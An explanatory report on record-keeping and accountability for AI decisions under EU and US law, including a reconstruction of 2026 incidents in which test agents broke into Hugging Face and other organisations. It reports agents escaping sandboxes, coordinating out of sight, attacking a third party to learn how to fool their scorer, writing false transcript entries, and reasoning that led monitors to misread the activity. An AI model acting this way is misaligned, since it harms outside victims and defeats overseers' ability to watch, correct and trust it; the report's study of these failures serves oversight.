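Human oversight can be hard to prove. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on a European Commission discussion site, imagines a clinician who overrides an AI recommendation. It asks whether the hospital could show, six months later, what she saw on the screen, which version of the model produced the recommendation and how confident the model was. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* says companies tend to offer an organisational chart as evidence. It lists better evidence: the named reviewer, her decision authority, what triggers an intervention, whom she escalates to, and a record of what happens when the system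 behaves abnormally.

A company could have all of this and still have a reviewer who misses nearly everything. Neither article expressly requires anyone to measure a miss rate. Planting false cases would be the most direct way to show that oversight is effective, and is close to the evidence Green wants in advance. The objection therefore seems stronger against how companies are likely to comply than against the duty itself.

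### Records

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be capable of logging events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12*. *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, from a guide by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lists the three purposes the logs must serve. They should help identify situations in which the system may become a risk or has changed substantially. They should also help the provider monitor the system after selling it and help the deployer monitor it in use, but the list does not include answering a person the system has harmed.

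The Act specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification. According to *Article 12 record keeping*, those logs must show when each use began and ended, which reference database the system searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result. The provider of a system that decides on benefits must choose the log fields itself, and might leave out the version of the rule behind each refusal. Article 12 also does not require logs to be tamper-evident.

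Providers and deployers must both keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* sets out the provider's duty, and Article 26 sets out the deployer's. The Future of Life Institute notes that banks and other financial institutions keep the logs with the documentation that financial law already requires.

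Each company's duty covers only logs "under its control". Suppose a benefits office buys an agent from a developer that rents its model from a third company. If only the third company stores the model's stated reasoning, neither the office nor the developer has to keep it. The Omnibus partly addresses this by requiring the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs, and by adding fines if they don't. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless they supply a general-purpose AI model. This duty, too, starts in December 2027 at the earliest.

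Retaining logs is of little use if nobody can find them. IAPP's article on evidence gaps notes that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often can't prove that the policies cover a particular AI system or that anyone knows how to retrieve its records.

### Explanations

Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" from a deployer that used a high-risk system in a decision about her. The deployer must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and she considers it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers Annex III systems except those used in critical infrastructure. The article sets no deadline for the reply.

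The right to an explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act applies only where no other EU law already provides it. The GDPR provides a similar right. Its Article 15 entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions that fall under Article 22. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, has published an argument that Article 86 may therefore have limited practical effect. Article 86 mainly adds coverage of decisions in which a person took a real part. For example, a loan applicant refused by an officer who considered a score alongside other documents could use Article 86 but perhaps not the GDPR.

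BEUC, the European consumer organisation that campaigned for the right to an explanation, says in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that an explanation must let the consumer challenge the decision effectively. "Our system assessed your application using several factors" would fail that test because the consumer couldn't dispute any of it.

In 2025 the Court of Justice clarified what explanation the GDPR requires for an automated decision. A phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, in terms she could understand, and that a mathematical formula would not be enough. An acceptable explanation could tell her how much the result would have changed if her data had been different.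 An organisation can provide this if it can rerun the decision with one input changed.

### Reporting incidents

Article 73 is meant to help authorities learn about faults that may affect many people, whereas an explanation helps one person. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), a consultation on draft guidance, lists accountability and early detection of risks among the article's aims. Serious incidents under the article include deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

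The provider must report to the authority in the country where the incident happened. Blue Note Logic's *Reporting of serious incidents* quotes the deadlines. The report is due as soon as the provider establishes a causal link to the AI system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident. The limit is two days for the most urgent cases, such as disruption of critical infrastructure, and ten days for a death. The provider must then investigate, but until it has told the authorities, it can't alter the system in a way that might affect later findings about the cause.

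Deployers often learn of harm first, and they must inform the provider immediately. If the provider can't be reached or doesn't answer within 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's duties, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*. The authorities have seven days from receiving a report to take appropriate measures.

None of these deadlines starts until somebody notices the harm, and a single wrong refusal would probably look too minor to count as a serious incident. If an investigation later showed that wrong refusals mainly affected people with foreign-looking names, the provider would have to consider reporting a breach of discrimination law.

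### Disclosure in court

A victim who sues needs evidence that the company usually holds. The European Union's Product Liability Directive, formally *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), gives her a way to get it. Software counts as a product under the directive. She has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. The older rules, from 1985, still apply to products on the market before 9 December 2026.

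Suppose a company releases an agent in January 2027 that tidies the files on home computers, and the agent deletes a man's only copies of his family photographs. His case would go roughly as follows:

1. He gives the court enough facts to make his claim plausible, such as timestamps showing that the photographs disappeared while the agent was running.
2. The court orders the company to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, such as the agent's log and its test results. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. It can also require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form.
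3. If the company fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the agent was defective.
4. Since losing files is typical of a defect in a file-tidying agent, the court also presumes that the defect caused the loss.
5. The company can rebut either presumption, for example by proving that his disk had failed.

The presumption makes it risky to hide a bad log, because the court will assume the defect that the log might have revealed. The outcome is much less clear if the company never kept a log. The duty covers evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so a company without a log can argue that it had nothing to disclose. On that reading, a company that kept no records is better off than one that kept them and refuses to hand them over.

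A court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult for the man to prove and he shows that what he alleges is likely. His timestamps might be enough to show that. Once Article 12 applies, he could also argue that a missing log for a high-risk system breaches a mandatory safety requirement, and that the court should therefore presume a defect. He would have to persuade the court that the logging rule is meant to protect against the kind of damage he suffered.

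The AI Act's minimum period for keeping logs, six months, is much shorter than the time a victim has to sue. She has three years, starting when she knows, or should know, about the damage, the defect and whom to hold liable. A company could therefore delete its logs after six months and face a claim two years later.

Only natural persons can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and loss of data not used for professional purposes. PocketOS could not have claimed for its deleted database, because it is not a natural person and the data was professional. Scott Shambaugh probably could not have claimed for the agent's attack on him either, because the directive doesn't cover damage to reputation. The directive also excludes free and open-source software developed outside commercial activity.

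Where it does apply, it eases some of the difficulties of tracing responsibility. If several companies are liable for the same damage, courts can hold each of them liable for the whole amount. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive, a companion to the Product Liability Directive, for claims that depend on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and presume that a defendant who disobeyed had breached its duty of care. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year. Claimants depend on national law for losses that the Product Liability Directive does not list.

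### The United States

The US has no general federal law on automated decisions, but some older laws apply whether a person or a program decides. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, for instance, requires lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit, and its regulations generally require them to keep records of a consumer's application for 25 months.

California has the most detailed state rules. Its privacy regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, and businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions, which covers significant decisions about lending, housing, education, jobs and healthcare. Businesses must notify people beforehand and give them an explanation on request. They must also let people opt out unless an exception applies, such as when people can appeal to a person who can overturn the decision.

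California also defines human involvement. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. If any of these is missing, the law may treat the decision as automated. Illinois requires much less. Since January 2026, employers there have had to tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as hiring and promotion.

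### A refused insurance claim

Suppose an insurer in an EU country uses an AI agent to settle home insurance claims. In December 2026 a pipe bursts overnight in a customer's kitchen. She claims €6,000, and the agent rejects the claim because it concludes that the pipe had leaked slowly for months, and her policy excludes damage from slow leaks.

| What she might rely on | What she can demand | If the insurer kept no record of the decision |
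|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A person to reconsider the claim | The person can still decide it afresh from the claim file |
| GDPR, Article 15 | An explanation of how the agent used her data | The insurer can't give a truthful one |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Nothing, because Annex III doesn't cover home insurance claims | No difference |
| Product Liability Directive | Nothing, because a refused payment isn't listed damage | No difference |
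| Her insurance contract | The €6,000 | The insurer may struggle to defend the refusal |

The customer's best first step is to ask for human intervention. The insurer might argue that the refusal isn't significant enough for Article 22, but €6,000 is a large sum for most households and the decision concerns her rights under a contract. A reviewer who has the photographs and the plumber's report can conclude that the pipe burst and pay the claim without knowing why the agent refused it. The customer would then have lost nothing because of the missing record, but the insurer still wouldn't know what had gone wrong or who else it had refused for the same reason.

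If the reviewer upholds the refusal, the customer can ask for an explanation, and the insurer normally has one month to reply. If it has no record of what the agent relied on, it can only describe how the agent generally works, which is less than the Court of Justice requires. The customer can complain to the data protection authority, where the lack of records counts against the insurer because the GDPR requires it to show that it complied. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

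None of that gets her the €6,000, because a breach of the GDPR doesn't prove that the pipe burst. She can claim compensation for the breach itself, but she has to prove that it harmed her.

To get the money, the customer has to sue under the contract. National rules differ, but commonly the customer has to prove the damage and the insurer has to prove that an exclusion applies. Here the insurer would need evidence of a slow leak, and a log entry reading "refused, code 14" isn't evidence of one. If the agent had inferred the leak from stains in a photograph that the insurer then deleted, the insurer would probably lose. Many customers will never go to court over €6,000, and even more won't over €300.

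If a public authority had refused her unemployment benefit instead, Article 86 would give her a right to an explanation because Annex III covers that use, subject to the doubts about whether the article has any effect yet. But if the authority installed its system before December 2027 and didn't change its design, the AI Act wouldn't require logs from it until August 2030.

The EU's AI Act might not cover a program like Michigan's MiDAS. The definition in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* covers systems that infer from their input how to generate decisions, but MiDAS applied if-then rules that people had written. Article 22 of the older GDPR is not limited to systems that infer, so a person in the EU whom MiDAS accused of fraud would have had to rely on the GDPR instead.

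## Reconstructing an incident nobody was watching: OpenAI and Hugging Face, 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to, and OpenAI didn't find out until a week after the intrusion ended.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran them in sandboxes, computers meant to isolate each agent from the internet and from other agents. It left off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Tens of thousands of agents ran without human review. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that about 95% of the agents in the attack used a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.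 The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for the research group Redwood Research.

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August. Hugging Face found that the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that seemed related to the benchmark.

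### From the first message to the halt

OpenAI's technical report dates the main events, and the staff's part in them, as follows:

| Date | What the agents did | Who at OpenAI noticed | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left a note on an internal server asking other agents for a missing file | Nobody | None |
| Late May | Exchanged more notes and reached the internet without permission | An internal team | Not reported |
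| 27 June | Scanned the research network | On-call responders, after an alert | Advised that the test could continue |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the server, having already taken administrator control of it | Security responders, after an alert | Took the server offline and revoked credentials |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again and started a new message board | Nobody | None |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Nobody | None |
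| 19 July | Attacked OpenAI's own systems | Security responders, after an alert at 12:03 UTC | Began stopping the tests at 17:37 |

Sixty-eight days passed between the first note and the halt. The team that saw the activity in late May already knew about the message board and the forbidden internet access, the two things that later let the agents work together against Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders who handled the July security incident didn't know about the board or understand its significance. It doesn't state whether the team had tried to tell anyone.

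The on-call responders had the best chance to prevent the intrusion. By 27 June they had traced the alert to an ExploitGym run and found that its agents were using the server as a message board. They advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. OpenAI hasn't published the responders' reasons, but agents probing a network may have looked fairly normal in a test that asks agents to break into software. Eight days later, the leaders in charge still didn't know about the message board.

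On 5 July, OpenAI responded as a company normally would to a security breach. Staff shut down the compromised server, rebuilt it, blocked the weakness that the agents had used and told the software's maker about it. The rebuild also wiped the message board. But the agents still had the same hard tasks and still tended to look for ways around them. Tests resumed on 7 July, and agents had a new board running by the following afternoon. Since the responders had preserved the old server's storage, they could probably have read the agents' messages before resuming the tests.

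OpenAI already had automatic monitors that read models' stated reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it wasn't running them on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be optimistic, because the company had improved its monitoring with hindsight from this investigation. An earlier alert would also have helped only if someone had acted on it, which the responders on 27 June did not do.

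The alert that finally led OpenAI to halt the tests concerned the agents' activity inside OpenAI. It came about 199 hours after the agents first extracted data from a Hugging Face server, which was 97% of the time between that extraction and the start of the halt. OpenAI took another five and a half hours to begin stopping the tests. The delay after the alert still mattered, because agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, more than two and a half hours into it.

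Stopping everything took longer. On 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and disabled 311 storage areas the agents had used for messages. OpenAI reported that all work with this family of models had been shut down by 23 July, but it found another version still running and stopped it on 29 July. It is now building tools that can halt every test of a given type at once.

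OpenAI now also expects responders to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. If this rule had been in place on 27 June and somebody had classed the alert as severe, the responders would have needed a reason to let the test continue.

The two accounts OpenAI published on 26 August differ slightly about its earlier failures. In the technical report, OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while in the blog post it writes that they "should have". OpenAI admits only in the blog post that staff ought to have acted on what they knew.

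### What Hugging Face could establish

Hugging Face ended the intrusion without help from OpenAI. Its security system, which uses a language model to separate serious signals from routine ones, flagged the attack. The last agent action the company later recovered dates from the afternoon of 13 July, about 58 hours after the agents first extracted data from its servers. Much of the attack happened over a weekend. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

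By 16 July, Hugging Face had analysed more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack, worked out which credentials the attacker had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that an autonomous system of AI agents carried out the whole attack. The company still didn't know which model was behind the agents. It suggested either a commercial model that someone had tricked into ignoring its rules or an open-weight model without restrictions. Both guesses were wrong, because the main model was available only inside OpenAI.

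Most of this evidence came from outside Hugging Face's own logs. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's later timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. The agents had taken over a computer belonging to neither company and used it as a base. While fighting the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from that computer and then matched them with its own. The timeline includes only the actions the company could recover, so the real total may be higher. A victim that couldn't get into the attacker's base would have had much less evidence.

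At one minute per action, a person would need 293 hours to read the list, or more than seven working weeks. Most of the actions failed, according to Fortune (2026), but an investigator has to read a failed action before dismissing it. Hugging Face used AI agents to finish in hours work that it says would usually take days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator handling attack code from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own computers. Any organisation that expects to investigate such an attack would benefit from having a suitable model ready beforehand.

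### Matching the victim's record with the operator's

On 17 July, the day after the disclosure, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Neither company knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible.

The connection emerged on 20 July. While investigating the alert about its own systems, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored with an outside service. It asked Hugging Face to replace them, and Hugging Face said it had already replaced two of them after the attack. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the address of OpenAI's internal server and the same outside storage account. It isn't clear when Hugging Face first saw that address, which alone would have been weak evidence because attackers often work through other people's computers. OpenAI publicly took responsibility on 21 July.

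Each company could answer questions that the other couldn't:

| Question | Hugging Face's record | OpenAI's records |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agents do to Hugging Face? | Much of it, including which systems and data they reached | The commands they sent and the results they received |
| Which model was acting? | Unknown on 16 July | The research model and GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Who was running it? | Unknown on 16 July | OpenAI |
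| What task did the agents have? | Inferred later | The ExploitGym instructions |
| How did they coordinate? | Signs of many short-lived sandboxes | Their messages to one another |
| What did staff know beforehand? | Nothing | Alerts and the responses to them |

One advantage of the victim's record over the operator's is that the operator can't rewrite it. If OpenAI had played down the intrusion, Hugging Face could have contradicted it. But Hugging Face depended on OpenAI to identify the attacker, and OpenAI discovered that its agents were responsible only because they had also set off an alert on its own systems. If the agents had left those systems alone after 13 July, Hugging Face might still think the attacker was a criminal.

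Not knowing who is responsible can be dangerous in itself. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before anyone knew its source. Schneier argues that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have become an international crisis. A mistaken suspicion that such a model was responsible could have done damage in the four days between the disclosure and the match.

### Why the agents attacked

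Hugging Face inferred from its evidence that the agents' goal was to steal the benchmark's solutions. Wijk and colleagues reached a different conclusion because they could read the agents' stated reasoning and messages.

The analysis covered about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and a copy of the main message board. Roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Within hours of starting the board, agents had worked out how to produce the secret code that each task required as proof of success. But they had read about the benchmark and expected the automatic scorer to check whether they had obtained the code legitimately. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it.

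OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make this check. The agents had attacked another company to get information about an obstacle that didn't exist, and OpenAI confirms that the attack didn't improve their scores.

OpenAI's records also show why some agents were so persistent. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of these may be impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 93% of those discussed on the message board. A company that knew only Hugging Face's theory might hide the solutions better. With OpenAI's evidence, it would also look for impossible tasks and give agents a way to report them and stop.

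In their reasoning, the agents often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task. One described it as "arguably unauthorized" and went on anyway, while another called the activity "clearly unethical" and declined to take part. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for some time joined in. The stated reasoning is hard to dismiss here because it fits the agents' messages and actions.

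### How far to trust the transcripts

Wijk and colleagues checked how complete their evidence was by choosing 100 messages at random and looking for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the main board. They believed they had a little over 90% of those agents' activity there, because individual transcripts had gaps, some of which arose when a sandbox reset and erased part of an agent's recent history. The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so the team estimated them and tested its method against 20 exact times from OpenAI.

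The accuracy of the transcripts is harder to establish. The agents expected the scorer to read them, and some found a way to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contain false entries of this kind. In one, the recorded command should have printed "REAL", but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST". The team found only small, obvious tests, but it couldn't rule out more skilful false entries, which a reader would be less likely to notice.

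This is difficult to reconcile with OpenAI's own report that none of the attempts it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". The graders and monitors may use a different log from the transcripts OpenAI gave the reviewers, but neither document explains the discrepancy. Wijk and colleagues hadn't seen OpenAI's report before they published theirs. Hugging Face's logs could help resolve the discrepancy, because a request that an agent hid from its own transcript would still have reached Hugging Face's servers.

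The message board has a similar weakness, because OpenAI copied it on 20 July, the day after agents gained control of the systems the board ran on. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents altered the messages, and they saw no successful attempt to delete one, but they had no transcripts from 19 July to check.

The evidence was also hard to examine because there was so much of it. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Even if each transcript were only one million tokens long, one person would need more than thirty working years to read all 1,300. The team had six days at OpenAI's offices, so it gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack.

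These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, including missing a large amount of data. One described an agent submitting a malicious code change under a harmless-looking label, but didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The researchers saw no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol was lying to them, though they weren't confident they would have noticed. Using a model from another company would have reduced this risk.

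### What OpenAI has not disclosed

OpenAI's technical report omits the exact instructions the company gave its agents, as Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI told each agent to use only one specified weakness in its target and warned that other approaches would fail. An agent that followed these instructions would have had no reason to touch Hugging Face. Outsiders can't check the wording, or whether it covered what an agent should do if the task was impossible.

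OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from the outside review. It withheld some details of how the research model was trained and used, and allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than a hundred in a private version. The reviewers say they noted any other removal that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment, although OpenAI supplied about $400,000 worth of computing. They admit that they considered how their wording might affect companies' willingness to invite investigators in future.

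A more serious limitation is that OpenAI set the review's scope. The reviewers examined how the agents behaved between 26 June and 13 July, but not how OpenAI's staff responded, how well its safeguards worked or how training had produced the behaviour. The public has only OpenAI's account of the decision to let the test continue on 27 June. In it, OpenAI names nobody and gives no reasons, though the company says it is still reviewing how its staff handled the early signals.

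Those reasons could matter legally. Schneier asks why the authorities aren't charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. Offences under that Act generally require someone to have acted knowingly or intentionally. The alerts, messages and notes from late May and June might establish what OpenAI's employees knew or intended, which the agents' transcripts can't do. But evidence that employees knew agents were misusing an internal server would fall well short of showing that they intended the agents to break into another company.

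Some questions may be impossible to answer from the surviving records. For example, the reviewers don't know why many agents stopped at about the same time early on 12 July, greatly reducing the activity against Hugging Face.

### Four incidents in Anthropic's stored transcripts

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to start searching its own test records on 23 July, and it stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. By 24 July it had found three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July. The two it could initially reach hadn't noticed anything.

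In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a group of transcripts that its first search had missed. They contained a fourth incident, from January. The first search had covered 141,006 test runs in which the company thought Claude could have reached the internet. The January incident was not in those runs, so reading them more carefully would not have revealed it.

The discoveries took very different lengths of time:

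| Incident | When it happened | When the operator identified it | What led to the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | From 11 July | 20 July, nine days later | An alert about other activity, then a match with the victim's evidence |
| Anthropic's first three | April at the earliest | 24 July, up to about 16 weeks later | OpenAI's disclosure |
| Anthropic's fourth | January | August, six to eight months later | Collecting transcripts for outside reviewers |

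Anthropic had the evidence, but nobody had read it closely enough. Keeping the transcripts let the company find the incidents once it had a reason to look, though it didn't stop the models or alert the victims. A company that kept its transcripts only for the AI Act's six-month minimum might have lost the January evidence before anyone looked for it.

Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Rediscovering the known cases is reassuring, but the search could still have missed an incident that left none of the expected signs. The four exclude an incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*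 (2026), the testers in that incident had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access.

### Revising the explanation

The stored transcripts also let Anthropic correct its own account. In July it had described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures than model failures. Claude's stated reasoning repeatedly referred to the real internet as a simulation, and Anthropic had largely accepted that the models believed this. In September, Anthropic concluded that it shouldn't have made such strong claims on that basis.

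Anthropic had tested whether Claude Mythos 5 attacked only because it thought its surroundings were simulated. It restarted models partway through the transcripts and changed the evidence they saw. If the explanation were right, clearer signs of the real internet should have stopped the model. These signs made it more likely to mention possible harm but barely changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to recklessness and to biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

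The tests also cast doubt on a more encouraging result. One research model had stopped its attack after concluding that its target was real, and in July Anthropic had cited this as a reason for cautious optimism. When Anthropic reran the model from points in the same transcript, the model usually continued the attack, so its original decision to stop may have been luck.

Misleading reasoning can also defeat a monitor that relies on it. Anthropic tried a new set of monitors on the first three incidents. The monitors missed the one involving Mythos 5 because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. OpenAI's estimate that its monitors would have caught its own agents in time may not hold for a model that gives innocent reasons for its actions.

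The METR and Redwood team could not run similar tests on OpenAI's research model because OpenAI had deactivated it, encrypted it and barred its own researchers from using it. That was a sensible way to contain the model, but it prevented the team from checking whether the reasons in its transcripts had driven its behaviour. OpenAI still has the model in restricted storage, so it could let investigators run it later in a properly isolated setting.

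METR wants outside investigators to have that kind of access and to be able to analyse training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR has counted 44 incidents in which large developers' agents escaped from a test environment, fabricated results or did something their users hadn't wanted.

Anthropic has agreed to broader terms for METR's investigation of its four incidents than OpenAI set for its review. The investigation will last at least eight weeks and can cover transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. METR may also question employees, and Anthropic will allow them to share confidential information. Similar access at OpenAI could help explain why staff decided on 27 June to let the test continue, which the agents' transcripts don't show.

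## Whether a missing record is a risk separate from autonomy

Several groups of experts treat record-keeping as a separate concern from autonomy. Nian and colleagues hold that no agent system can be accountable without auditability, and the Singapore Consensus on AI safety research (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists auditability, interruptibility and human oversight as separate principles. However, listing them separately does not show that they are separate risks. OpenAI kept more than a thousand transcripts of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and the transcripts did not stop the attack. That might suggest that the real danger was letting the agents run unwatched, and that records matter only for clearing up afterwards.

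### Four combinations

A system can have a reviewer or not, and a usable accountability trail or not:

| | With a trail | Without a trail |
|---|---|---|
| **With a reviewer** | Face matching as the EU's AI Act will require it: two people confirm each match, and the log names them | A shop manager who approves refunds over the phone and writes nothing down |
| **Without a reviewer** | Anthropic's cybersecurity tests: nobody approved the agents' actions, but the company stored the transcripts | MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked a matplotlib volunteer, as far as its victim could tell |

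In practice, human review and records often disappear together, so a company that replaces its reviewers with an agent and then sees more harm can't easily tell which loss caused it. A clean test would take a hundred similar companies, have half of them discard their records, and count the harm after a year. Nobody seems to have run such a test, so the argument that a missing record is a separate risk relies on arithmetic and history.

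A missing record is a separate risk if removing the record, and changing nothing else about the system, increases the expected harm. We can apply this test to the refund shop's two agents, which make the same number of mistakes but keep different records.

### Two incidents or twenty

Suppose the agent refuses refunds on gifts because the name on the receipt isn't the claimant's. Each wrong refusal harms a customer but also gives the shop a chance to find and fix the fault. If the probability that it does so is *p* after each incident, the fault causes 1 ÷ *p* incidents on average, including the one that leads to the repair.

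With an audit trail, staff investigating a complaint can see the receipt, the rule and the refusal together. Suppose this gives them a 50% chance of finding the fault. Without the trail, they have only a claim number, an amount and a time, and they may reasonably put the refusal down to bad luck. Suppose their chance of finding the fault is then only 5%.

| | With a trail | Without a trail |
|---|---|---|
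| Chance of a repair after each incident | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Average number of incidents | 2 | 20 |
| Chance that the fault survives 10 incidents | 0.1% | 60% |
| Chance that the fault survives 50 incidents | Practically zero | 8% |

The two probabilities are invented, but a gap of this size isn't absurd. *When Only the Final Text Survives* reports that fault-finding methods identified the agent responsible for a failure in 33% to 54% of cases when the transcripts were intact, and in at most 4.2% after the researchers removed the agents' names. Identifying the agent is only a step towards repairing it, so the chance of a repair would be lower in both cases. Even a trail that raised the chance of a repair from 0.05 to 0.1 would halve the number of incidents.

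The formula fits badly if a fault affects every claim at once, because hundreds of refusals would go out before anyone investigated the first. In that case it makes more sense to count how many times the same fault comes back before somebody removes it.

### Paying people back

Suppose the gift fault makes the shop refuse 400 customers an average of $40 each before it finds the cause, and one in twenty of them complains. If the shop has a trail, it can search for every refusal where the names differed and pay all 400 customers a total of $16,000. Without a trail, it can pay $800 to the 20 who complained. It could invite everyone else to claim again, but it would struggle to tell a wrongly refused customer from a cheat.

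Both agents made the same mistake the same number of times, but without the trail, 380 people still haven't got their money back. This argument holds even if nobody learns from the fault, so it is hard to dismiss the missing trail as a side effect of autonomy. It does assume that money can repair the harm and that the shop is willing to look.

The number of customers a shop expects to repay also affects how careful it is beforehand. Suppose a $4,000 test would have found the fault before launch. A shop that expects to repay everyone would run the test to avoid paying $16,000. If it expects to hear from only 20 people, the test would cost $4,000 and save it only $800. Without the test, the wrong refusals would leave it with $15,200 of its customers' money.

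Many managers would run the test anyway, out of decency or concern for the shop's reputation. MJ Rathbun's operator was anonymous and had no reputation at stake. The incentive also depends on who can obtain the record. If only the shop can read it, the shop can avoid paying by leaving it unread. A legal duty to keep records therefore does little to encourage care without a separate duty to disclose them.

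### 3,000 decisions with no recorded harm

The shop now wants its agent to handle warranty claims too, so it runs a trial without a reviewer. After 3,000 decisions, the log records no harm, but the true harm rate could still be above zero. If the agent harmed one customer in 1,000, the chance of 3,000 decisions without harm would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. Any higher rate would make a clean trial even less likely, so the 95% upper bound on the harm rate is about 0.1%.

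This assumes that the log captures every harm. If it captures only one in ten, then an agent that harms 1% of customers produces recorded harms at a rate of 0.1%, and it has the same 5% chance of a clean log. The upper bound is therefore 1%. At 10,000 decisions a day, the shop can rule out more than 100 harmed customers a day, when a complete log would have let it rule out more than 10. The general rule is:

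upper bound on the harm rate ≈ 3 ÷ (number of decisions × share of harms recorded)

The shop could get back to 0.1% by extending the trial to 30,000 decisions, but only if it knows that the log captures a tenth of the harms. If it doesn't know the share, it can learn very little from a longer run of days with no logged harms. It could estimate the share by planting errors and counting how many the log captures, although real harms may be harder to spot than planted ones.

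A person could instead watch the whole trial and write down what went wrong. This might work about as well as a good log, because her notes would serve as the record, but she would miss some errors too.

Even if the agent is harmless, the missing record is a problem because the shop can't show that the agent is harmless. The shop has to either keep paying for reviewers it doesn't need or extend the agent's powers without evidence that it's safe.

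### The flash crash

US regulators faced a similar choice over automated share trading. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones industrial average, an index of large US companies, fell nearly 600 points in five minutes, according to Newsday's *New rule demands improved stock tracking* (2012). Regulators eventually concluded that a firm had run a computerised selling program in an already strained market. The firm's $4.1 billion trade set off a chain of events that ended with investors pulling their money out, the Associated Press (2012) reported.

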